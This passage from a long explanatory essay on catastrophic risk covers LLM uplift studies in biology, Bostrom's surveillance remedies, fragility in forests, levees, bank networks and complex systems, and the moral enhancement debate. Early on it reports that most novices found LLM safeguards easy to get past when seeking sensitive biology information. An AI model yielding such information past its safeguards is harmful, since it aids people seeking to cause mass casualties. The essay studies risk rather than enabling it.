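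If misuse rose in the same proportion, the 63% yearly risk for a million people in the earlier example would become about 73%, with a range of 50% to 90%. This calculation illustrates the uncertainty and is not a forecast of attacks, because the trial did not measure motives or the ability to make a weapon. Participants also had a laboratory provided, did not have to obtain materials, and could practise the steps separately.

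LLMs helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology questions and design problems to two groups of novices, of 10 and 47 people. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

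The results are compatible if the remaining obstacle is practical skill. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video shows how to keep a sample sterile better than text does. The LLMs also often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Trained biologists are better at spotting such errors, so a small benefit for novices does not imply a small benefit for experts.

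Practical skill may not remain an obstacle for long. Both studies used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case, particularly if people combine LLMs with tools that automate laboratory work. Cyberattacks need no laboratory work, so the trial gives little reassurance about whether LLMs could help hackers. People already have motives for hacking. Bostrom notes that hackers have disabled city services for ransom and attacked out of ideology or curiosity, though far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons.

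### Surveillance and world government as remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them much more effectively, or establish strong global governance. He rejects a complete halt to technology as unrealistic, and says permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Avoiding particularly dangerous research is more practical, but it protects only against dangers people can foresee. He thinks changing motives offers only partial protection.

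The remaining options are policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can send police or a drone. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. It might stop a lone attacker, but it would not stop a state from launching a first strike. Preventing that would require global governance strong enough to enforce disarmament.

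But such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that extremists could capture a world government and prevent any alternative from being tried. He adds that rulers with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of their own population without facing revolt or economic collapse.

Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system before a specific threat appears, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Most of it would stay switched off, and several independent bodies would have to approve its use. He concedes that this could still make oppression more likely, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis.

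Nielsen calls this an extreme solution and suspects there are better ones. But he thinks it is worth asking whether surveillance could protect freedom while suppressing only catastrophic risks, an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He is somewhat encouraged that large technology companies seem to have done little harm with their detailed knowledge of people's lives. Most past surveillance systems served the regimes that ran them and had little outside oversight, so he sees much room for better designs, though he does not have one yet.

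A permanent world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, so these remedies make people safer only if they prevent more risk than they create. Today people can flee a tyranny or learn from a better-run country, but a single world government would leave no other country to flee to or learn from. Nobody has measured either risk, and Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

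## How protection and interconnection make failures rarer but larger

A society can become fragile even if no one invents a weapon or intends harm. Engineers, bankers and planners protect ordinary systems against the shocks they expect, and cut spare capacity to save money. Most kinds of failure then become rarer, but the remaining failures can be much larger. A system is *robust yet fragile* if it resists the shocks its designers planned for but is unusually sensitive to others.

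Such a change can lower the average loss and still make a catastrophe possible. Suppose that small failures kill 1,000 people in a country every year. A reform prevents all of them but introduces a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills five million. The average toll falls by half, to 500 a year, and there is a 99% chance that a century will pass with no deaths from either kind of failure.

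### A forest designed to survive fire

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a model forest to show how good design can make failures rarer but larger. The model divides a square of land into cells, 32 by 32 in the paper's examples, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one cell. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. Empty cells stop the fire.

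The owner wants the highest yield Y, the average share of the land that still has trees after the spark:

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of cells planted and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns. If the owner plants at random, extra trees raise the yield only until about 59% of the cells are full. Beyond that point, clusters of trees connect, so a single fire can cross the whole forest and the yield falls.

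An owner who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Firebreaks take up land, so the best design puts most of them where sparks are common, dividing that area into small patches, and leaves large patches where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 this way, and the average fire was much smaller than in a random forest.

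Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a continuous version of the model in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* and found that the best patch area is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the chance of a spark per unit of area. In a hypothetical 2,000-hectare forest, sparks are 1,000 times as likely in the northern half as in the southern half. The southern patches should then be 100 times as large as the northern ones, say 100 hectares and one hectare. The table compares this design with equal patches that need the same total length of firebreak.

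| Design | Average loss, sparks as expected | Average loss, sparks equally likely everywhere | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised patches (1 and 100 hectares) | 1.1 hectares | 50.5 hectares | 100 hectares |
| Equal patches | 3.3 hectares | 3.3 hectares | 3.3 hectares |

When sparks fall where expected, the optimised forest loses a third as much as the evenly divided one. If the weather changes and sparks fall evenly, it loses 15 times as much, because half the sparks now land in the big southern patches.

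A flaw in a firebreak has a similar effect. One extra tree hardly matters in a random forest, but in an optimised forest it can let a fire spread from one patch to the next. If the tree stands between two southern patches, a single spark can burn 200 hectares.

Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not represent any real system and is "at best remotely connected with forest management". Newman and colleagues point out that it also gets the sizes of real fires wrong. In the model, fires above a given size are eight times as common as fires above four times that size, while in real forests they are only about twice as common. The model shows that optimising for expected shocks is enough to create fragility, but not how much of the fragility in a power grid or a food supply arises this way. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives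 analytical evidence of a similar trade-off in a broad class of networks. If a network responds linearly to disturbances, no design can maximise both its performance and its robustness to changes in its connections.

However, a designer may be able to avoid large fires by giving up very little yield. Newman and colleagues redesigned the forest for an owner who considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 for a cautious owner and to 0.888 for a very cautious one. Large fires became much rarer, and the owner no longer risked losing the whole forest. Newman and colleagues expect such a forest to cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the pattern of sparks, but they did not test this. They also warn that caution could reduce the yield more in other models. The fragility in this forest therefore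 comes from maximising the average yield, and an equally skilled designer can avoid most of it.

The forest's owner bears the whole loss from a large fire and so has good reason to be cautious, but in many real systems the people who choose the design bear only part of the loss.

### Building behind the levee

Flood protection encourages people to build on the land it protects, which geographers call the *levee effect*. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe, but eventually a flood comes that is higher than the levee.

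Suppose a river floods a plain every ten years and destroys 100 houses each time. A levee cuts the floods to one a century, but developers build behind it, and each flood now destroys 500 houses. The average loss falls from ten houses a year to five, but each flood is five times as destructive. The levee would raise the average loss only if each flood destroyed more than 1,000 houses.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50% compared with areas without levee protection. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

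Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, reports that 79% of the benefits needed to justify a levee project in New Orleans were to come from new development on the protected land, and only 21% from protecting existing buildings. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005 and killed more than 1,500 people in Louisiana. According to the National Research Council's *New Orleans Before and After Katrina* (2011), a hurricane 40 years earlier killed just over 80, when the levees were weaker and the city had about 190,000 more residents. The storms were different, so the comparison cannot show how many of the deaths resulted from building behind levees.

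Bangladesh offers a closer comparison because a levee has protected only the right bank of the Jamuna River since the 1960s, and only some stretches of it are reliably maintained. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas with different levels of protection. Population density had grown more where protection was better, and death rates in the 2017 flood were higher there too. Complacency may be part of the reason. But the study covers only four areas, and they may differ in other ways that affect flood deaths.

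Levees can still be worth building. According to research described by UC Davis, the Sny levees beside the Mississippi prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. But for up to a third of the homes behind them, the expected damage is higher than it would be without the levees, because a breach is so destructive.

Governments can limit the levee effect by controlling where people build. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* suggests that regulation may gradually have reversed it in the United States. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that since about 2000 American developers have built less on flood plains than expected, given the appeal of riverside and coastal land. But some of the danger may have moved to land just outside the regulated area.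 *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* finds that 24% of the country's developed land lies within 250 metres outside the official flood-plain boundary, where the rules treat land as safe even though floods can reach it.

### Banks that share their losses

Links between institutions can also make failures rarer but larger. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. If it borrowed a little from each of many banks, more banks lose money, but each loses less. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove that whether spreading the losses helps depends on the size of the shock.

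In a simple example, four banks each earn 110 in a normal year and owe 100 to outside creditors, such as depositors and staff, whom they must pay first. That leaves each bank a cushion of 10. Each bank also owes the other three a total of 60, and they owe it the same amount. If one bank loses 35 of its earnings, its cushion absorbs 10, and it pays the other banks 25 less than it owes them.

If the bank borrowed equally from the other three, each loses about 8.3, which its cushion can cover, so only the first bank fails.

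In a ring, where each bank borrows from just one neighbour, the first creditor loses the whole 25. It absorbs 10 and fails, passing on a loss of 15. The next bank also absorbs 10 and fails, passing on a loss of 5. The last bank can cover that, so three banks fail instead of one.

Now suppose the first bank loses 60, which is more than all four cushions combined. In the fully connected network, each lender loses more than its cushion and cannot pay its own debts in full, which adds to the others' losses. All four banks fail, and the first bank's outside creditors lose 20. If the banks had formed two separate pairs, two of them would have survived, but the outside creditors would have lost 40.

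| Links between the four banks | Failures after a loss of 35 | Failures after a loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 4 |
| Every bank linked equally to every other | 1 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

The general threshold is

ε* = n(a − v)

where n is the number of banks, a is what each normally earns and v is what each owes its outside creditors. In the example, ε* is 4 × 10 = 40. Provided that banks owe one another enough for losses to spread, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that full connection is the most stable arrangement when the loss is below ε*. Above it, full connection and the ring are equally bad, and a network of weakly linked groups does better than either. If p banks suffer a shock at once, the threshold for each falls to n(a − v)/p. Two simultaneous losses of just over 20 would therefore be enough to bring down all four banks.

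This is a theorem, so the conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold. The basic version assumes that the banks are the same size, that their loans are already fixed and that nobody rescues them. It also assumes that a lender loses when a borrower does badly but gains nothing extra when the borrower does well. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if gains and losses passed along links in the same way, the ring would be no more fragile than other regular networks. According to *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017), Gai and Kapadia found the same contrast between small and large shocks in a different model. Finding out how close a real banking system is to its threshold requires measurement.

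Banks will not necessarily choose the safest network. In a working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues show that a bank may consider the effect of its failure on its direct creditors but ignore the effect on everyone further along the chain.

The theorem also supports the main argument for interconnection, which is that trade works as insurance. Unlike an isolated village, a trading region whose harvest fails can buy grain from one whose harvest succeeded. This insurance works best when bad harvests are local, because nobody can create grain in a widespread shortage the way central banks can create money in a financial crisis. Exporters may also withhold grain. In 2007 and 2008, India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months.

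Separating a system into modules limits the spread of a large failure, as it did with the two pairs of banks. Living things also use this strategy, and *Design for Robustness* gives the example of a spider that sheds a leg under threat. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, recommend loosening connections and making a system's parts more varied. But modules provide less insurance against small shocks. After the smaller loss, two banks failed in the paired system and one failed in the fully connected system. The better design therefore depends on whether a system's owners worry more about small shocks or large ones.

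### Accidents that safety measures may not prevent

A bank can at least list its debts. In many technical systems, nobody knows all the ways in which the parts affect one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that meet two conditions:

- *Interactive complexity*: the parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand.
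- *Tight coupling*: the connection between parts is so direct that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely damages another before someone can correct it. Perrow thought a nuclear power station was both complex and tightly coupled.

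His leading case was the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed that it had closed. They also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Any one of these faults would have been manageable alone, but together they caused about half of the reactor core to melt, though nobody died.

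Perrow thought that the complexity of such systems requires operators who are free to investigate and improvise, but their tight coupling requires strict, centrally planned responses. He doubted that an organisation could do both. He also warned that safety devices add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. *Degeneracy* makes the same point about organisms, in which new components may protect against some conditions but create new weak points in others.

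In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They called them *high-reliability organisations*. US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control handle dangerous, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations if they see a danger. The crew combines strict routine with local judgement, which Perrow thought impossible.

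Aircraft land every day, so these crews practise constantly and see the results of their mistakes. No government can rehearse the loss of a continent's electricity in the same way. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their work shows that high reliability is possible but not how common it is.

Perrow's argument is harder to test than the banking theorem, because it is an interpretation of case histories and gives no accident rate. A plant that runs safely for 40 years does not refute him, since he allows that such accidents are rare. The two schools have also disagreed over accidents with nuclear weapons.

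Engineers often protect a system by adding spare parts. If one pump fails on 1 in 100 occasions, and a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both fail on only 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails on about 1 in 900 occasions. The second pump still helps, but much less than it would if the failures were independent.

Copies of the same program often have this weakness because they contain the same bugs. Even protective software can cause many computers to fail together. Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* cites a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled around 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Several independently written programs would be less likely to fail together, but they cost more to write and maintain.

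### Tainter on the cost of complexity

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter raised a similar concern about whole societies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and infrastructure. Each addition takes labour and energy. Because societies tend to adopt the easiest and most useful solutions first, later ones bring smaller benefits for the same labour and energy. Eventually little is left to meet a new crisis.

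As an invented example, suppose a society that devotes C units of resources to complexity gains 10√C units in benefits. If it devotes 25 units, it gains 50 and has a surplus of 25. If it devotes 64, it gains 80, but its surplus shrinks to 16. The simpler society could survive a drought that destroyed 20 units, but the same drought would ruin the more complex one, even though the complex society solves more problems. In Tainter's account, societies go past the point of largest surplus because they respond to one urgent problem at a time and cannot easily dismantle what they have built.

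Rome was one of Tainter's main cases. Conquest at first paid for itself, and after seizing the treasure of Macedonia, Rome stopped taxing its citizens' land in Italy in 167 BC. Once expansion ended, emperors had to pay for the defence of long frontiers out of each year's harvest. They reduced the silver content of their coins from nearly pure under the first emperors to less than 5% by about AD 270. Later emperors raised taxes to pay for a larger army and administration, and Tainter thought that many farmers eventually had little reason to support the empire.

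The historical record allows other readings. The eastern half of the Roman Empire was just as complex as the western half and lasted almost a thousand years longer. It was richer and easier to defend, so wealth and geography may explain the west's collapse better than the burden of complexity does. Historians also put more weight than Tainter did on invasions, civil wars and epidemics. Nobody has measured the return on complexity for a whole ancient society, so it is difficult to show that returns fell before a collapse and not because of it.

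New knowledge can also increase the benefits a society gets from the same spending. If an invention doubled the benefits in the example, the society spending 64 would have a surplus of 96 instead of 16. Tainter recognised that fossil fuels had a similar effect on industrial societies. His theory therefore predicts collapse only if innovation and new energy sources fail to keep up with the cost of new problems.

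### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that continued technological development could make systems more fragile, until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the capabilities people would gain from a dangerous invention, which he calls a black ball. Manheim argues that useful inventions, the white and grey balls, could be enough to make the world vulnerable, because they come to depend on one another as they accumulate.

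He starts with the same arithmetic that applies when many people have access to a weapon. If a system needs all of its components to work, their small, independent chances of failure accumulate. A system of 100 components that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing has a 9.5% chance of failing. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers, and a fault in any of these can affect thousands of farms at once.

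Dependence on a shared supplier can be hard to see. Car makers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12–13% of direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain.

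The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience.
2. Economic growth does not produce such abundance that resilience becomes cheap.
3. Weaknesses remain hard to find, so that some failures are unexpected.

He adds three conditions for fragility to lead to collapse. Societies must be unable to return to simpler technology. Failures must be rare enough that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs. And failures must trigger others or share a cause.

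Manheim expects firms to spend too little on preventing such a collapse. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it has no financial reason to protect others from the damage its failure would do. The resilience of the whole system is a public good, which nobody has enough reason to pay for even though everyone benefits from it.

Manheim argues that partial safety measures may even make matters worse, but does not measure how often this happens. People would fix or abandon a system if frequent failures revealed how fragile it was. If firms spend enough to make failures rare but not enough to eliminate them, the system keeps growing, and the eventual failure does more damage. France and Barcelona became safer after disasters exposed their weaknesses, but a system that almost never fails gives people few such chances to learn.

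Nobody in Manheim's scenario intends harm, so better policing and fewer destructive people would not help. He agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and strengthening global governance could reduce the danger, but he puts more weight on funding research into resilient technologies and finding hidden dependencies. These two measures carry much less risk of tyranny than universal surveillance.

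The hypothesis is a conjecture supported by examples, and some examples count against it. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive expected faults. Carlson and Doyle describe the same networks as robust to the loss of a router but very sensitive to software bugs. These descriptions are compatible, but they show that the direction of the trend depends on the type of shock. Manheim says that the risk is probably not yet critical and does not estimate when it would become so.

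### Whether such a failure could be global and permanent

None of these cases came close to destroying civilisation. The paint shortage delayed some cars. The CrowdStrike failure disrupted services around the world, but companies restored most of the computers within days or weeks. The western Roman Empire fell, but large states elsewhere survived. Predicting a global catastrophe from these events requires assuming that many essential systems would fail together and stay broken long enough for people to run out of food, water or medicine.

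Tainter thought that a state can no longer collapse alone, because its neighbours would absorb it or prop it up, and that any future collapse would therefore be worldwide. But the same support could prevent many failures from spreading, and Tainter had no past example to cite because there has never been a worldwide collapse.

Famine is the most plausible cause of mass death. By common estimates, synthetic nitrogen fertiliser helps feed roughly half of humanity, and making it requires large factories and a steady supply of energy. If production stopped worldwide for several years, billions of people could go hungry. Countries with grain reserves and local supplies of fuel and fertiliser would do better than others, which makes a complete collapse less likely.

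The evidence for fragility supports concern about a catastrophe from which people could recover much more strongly than concern about a permanent, existential one. Manheim argues that societies cannot easily go back to older methods, because companies scrap old equipment and skilled workers retire. That could make a recovery slow and costly. But survivors would still have books, tools and the knowledge that the lost technologies had once worked. People with none of these invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world.

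Fragility may cause most of its harm by making other shocks worse. A severe solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph lines and did little other damage. Torchbearer Community notes that a similar storm today would threaten power grids, satellites and high-frequency communications at once. The storm would be no stronger, so most of the added danger would come from what people have built since. Researchers who count only how often storms occur will miss this added danger.

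## Whether intelligence brings restraint

Greater capability would be less dangerous if it also made people more careful. Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question about enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or implants to improve healthy people. *Cognitive enhancement* would improve abilities such as memory, concentration and reasoning, while *moral enhancement* would improve motives and conduct, for example by making people more altruistic. The powerful treatments they discuss do not exist yet, but many of the arguments also apply to ordinary growth in knowledge.

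### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out the pessimistic case in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and expanded it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). It has four premises:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As scientific knowledge grows and spreads, small groups and eventually individuals become able to kill millions of people.
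3. In a population of billions, at least a few people will want to do this, and a few are enough.
4. Moral dispositions improve much more slowly than knowledge.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that, until someone finds an effective moral enhancement, scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and cognitive enhancement would add to the danger by speeding up that progress. They therefore consider research into moral enhancement urgent. In 2008 they opposed cognitive enhancement unless such research accompanied it.

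Persson and Savulescu (2011) support the first premise in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* by pointing out that most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few will ever have the chance to save as many. A human life depends on countless conditions, so a killer has to remove only one of them, whereas a rescuer who removes one threat leaves all the others in place. The extreme case is "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever, because disabling one doomsday machine does not stop the next.

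The philosopher John Harris rejects this premise in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He argues that permanent protection against a disease, such as the smallpox vaccine, may save more lives than the disease ever took. Persson and Savulescu reply that the final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a deliberate release could spread the virus much faster and require less medical knowledge.

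Persson and Savulescu's premise that it is easier to harm than to benefit is plausible for single acts, but it doesn't show that attackers usually win. They acknowledge that laws and safety measures discourage pilots and doctors, who could kill hundreds of people, from misusing that power. Far more people work to prevent mass murder than to commit it. The asymmetry matters most for weapons so destructive that one successful attacker among many possible ones could cause a catastrophe.

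The fourth premise is weaker. Persson and Savulescu think people have improved little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how much technology has advanced. But they cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. Anthropologists dispute how typical such violent societies were. If the estimate is right, deaths in war fell twentyfold relative to population without the use of drugs to improve morality.

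States, courts and trade may have made people behave better without much changing their dispositions, but better conduct lowers the risk of catastrophe whatever its cause. Persson and Savulescu argue, however, that weapons have become so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life. The overall change in risk therefore depends on whether conduct has improved faster than destructive power has grown, and nobody has measured the two on a common scale.

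Persson and Savulescu have been inconsistent about how far their conclusion goes. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes them as writing that the growth of knowledge will be "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". Harris took this as a judgment against science. In their reply, they said they had claimed only that progress was worse in one respect. But they also speculated that technological development has been worse overall since about the mid-twentieth century, and will be for as long as people cannot responsibly handle the weapons it produces. They denied wanting to pause cognitive enhancement, which they said might speed up the search for moral enhancement.

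### Whether moral enhancement can come first

That last concession responds to a difficulty that the ethicist Elizabeth Fenton (2010) describes in *The perils of failing to enhance*. A biological moral enhancement would itself require major scientific advances, so slowing science down would delay it, but speeding science up would add to the knowledge that a destructive minority could use.

Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and thought it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton objects that the gain is not small for people who live with disease, disability or failing harvests. She adds that halting scientific progress may not be safe either, because humanity may already face dangers that only better science can remove.

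Her example is climate change, which she says people will almost certainly fail to solve without cognitive enhancement. That is too strong. Engineers without enhancement cut the cost of electricity from large solar plants by more than 80% during the 2010s, though emissions remain high. But she is right that the risk of pursuing enhancement has to be compared with the risk of forgoing it.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a way around the delay. Regulators would first allow cognitive enhancement only for researchers trying to develop safe moral enhancements. Once they succeeded, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first.

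This would keep the number of enhanced people small at the most dangerous stage, but it relies on choosing them well. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job was to protect people from anthrax by working on vaccines. He died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

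The later stage may not reach everyone who is dangerous. Suppose that Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" numbers about 8,000 people, and that 99% of humanity takes a moral enhancement that always works. If the other 1% are a random sample, about 80 dangerous people remain. If dangerous people are the ones who refuse, all 8,000 could remain. They would not need cognitive enhancement themselves if they could use other people's discoveries.

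A government could make the treatment compulsory, as Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008. Rakić and Ćirković oppose this in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016) because it could lead to political repression and even totalitarian rule. They also criticise Persson and Savulescu's imagined "God Machine", which would detect a person's decision to commit an atrocity and change their mind. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. Voluntary treatment avoids the danger of tyranny but may not reach the people most likely to cause a catastrophe, so choosing between voluntary and compulsory treatment resembles choosing between privacy and Bostrom's universal surveillance.

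### Whether better reasoning makes people better

If better reasoning improved morals by itself, nobody would have to choose whether to develop cognitive or moral enhancement first. Harris argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. His example is racism, which depends partly on false beliefs that education can correct.

Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they doubt it is enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. They suspect that much opposition to racism hides a hostility to outsiders that can return when resources become scarce, and they cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Rakić and Ćirković likewise argue that a person could come to understand that a prejudice is wrong without becoming motivated to act on that understanding.

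Harris is more convincing about accidents. He notes that incompetent or stupid people with access to dangerous weapons are a threat even if they mean well, and Persson and Savulescu accept this. A well-meaning scientist who can foresee how an experiment might go wrong can act more safely without any change of motive. Better reasoning would not necessarily make someone intent on mass murder less dangerous, because they could use it to plan an attack.

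In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon make the more basic objection that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be cleanly separated. They argue that cognitive enhancement should aim at a flourishing mind, not just more knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his friendships suffer and he can't make everyday decisions. He lacks wisdom, which they consider a moral good as well as a cognitive one, partly because most philosophers who write about wisdom think it incompatible with wickedness.

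Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as sympathy and gratitude, and many philosophers think that emotions contain judgements. To feel grateful, for example, is at least partly to judge that someone has done you a favour. On this view, a treatment that improved people's gratitude would also have to improve some of their thinking.

But the argument offers little protection against a drug that improves memory and concentration but not wisdom. Even if philosophers refused to call it a true cognitive enhancement, a hostile chemist could still take it. (Defining intelligence as adaptive has the same weakness.) Carter and Gordon accept that cognitive enhancement does not guarantee moral enhancement. They advise dropping the labels and asking what each treatment does, such as whether it makes people treat each other better or worse and whether it increases the risk that someone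 will create or use destructive technology.

### How moral enhancement could backfire

Harris warns that moral enhancement could do harm if it weakened some traits too far, because the traits that lead to wickedness are often the ones that a moral life requires. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas accepts this for some traits. Too much love for one's own family can make a person unfair to everyone else, but someone with none would hardly be more moral.

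A treatment could also strengthen a good motive but direct it at too few people. Researchers have often proposed the hormone oxytocin as a moral enhancer because early experiments suggested that it increases trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2010) gave it to men before they played games in groups. The hormone made them more generous towards their own group and, when they had reason to fear another group, more willing to harm it in defence. A larger study in 2020 failed to confirm the original effect on trust, so oxytocin may do little good or harm. The possibility is still real, since many people who kill for a nation or a cause believe they are protecting their own side.

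Stronger willpower carries a similar risk. A man who believes that humanity deserves to die, but cannot bring himself to act, becomes more dangerous if a treatment makes him act on his convictions. Rakić and Ćirković hope to create people who always do what they believe is right, but their proposal requires better moral beliefs as well as stronger motivation. Strengthening motivation alone would make fanatics more effective, even though it would also make good people more reliable.

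Philosophers have not settled these disputes. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues found 85 articles on moral bioenhancement (*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, 2014), but Kudlek still describes a polarised debate with no consensus (*Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, 2022).

### Why the net effect is open

In 2009, participants in an online forum debated whether raising human intelligence would protect against existential risk. Supporters expected smarter populations to cooperate better, choose better governments and produce more useful ideas. One wrote that if everyone became 1% smarter, daily life might look the same but the economy might grow by a few per cent.

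A sceptic replied that well-meaning, moderately intelligent people would cause many of the worst future dangers through accidents in biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI, so more such people could mean more risk. Another participant answered that greater capability strengthens both the people who cause risks and the people who prevent them. It is unclear from this alone which group gains more.

A simple model shows what a complete argument would need. Let a be the expected number of potentially catastrophic attacks and accidents a year, and s the share that people stop. The yearly hazard, as long as it is small, is approximately

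h = a(1 − s)

Suppose a is 0.01 and people stop 90% of these events, so the hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year. If greater capability doubles a, people must stop 95% to keep the hazard the same. If they stop 92%, the hazard rises to 1.6 in 1,000, and if they stop 97%, it falls to 0.6 in 1,000. In general, if capability multiplies a by k, the hazard falls only if the share of events that people fail to stop drops below 1/k of its old level.

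Some participants argued that attack is easier than defence. Others replied that people who can attack won't necessarily do so, and that smarter people might foresee the consequences and hold back. In the model, the first group expects s to stay too low, and the second expects a to rise less than the number of people able to attack. One participant suggested that above some level of intelligence everyone would be wise enough not to attack, but added that people would still have to reach that level safely.

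Supporters also cited a correlation between intelligence and good government. This is weak evidence, because the study used school test scores to estimate intelligence, and good governments may run better schools. Research on bias provides more direct evidence. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that more able students avoided some reasoning errors but were just as prone to many others. One of these was myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own position. This bias is particularly dangerous in a conflict, where each side has to judge the other's intentions.

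The same disagreement has since come up in a debate about AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), a blog post by someone who works on human intelligence amplification, discusses a worry that several people had raised. They thought that making more people highly intelligent might increase existential risk, because more people would build AI systems with dangerous aims. Those who expect a benefit have to show that the same gain in intelligence would do more for the people who make AI safe, or would persuade enough people not to build it.

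### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

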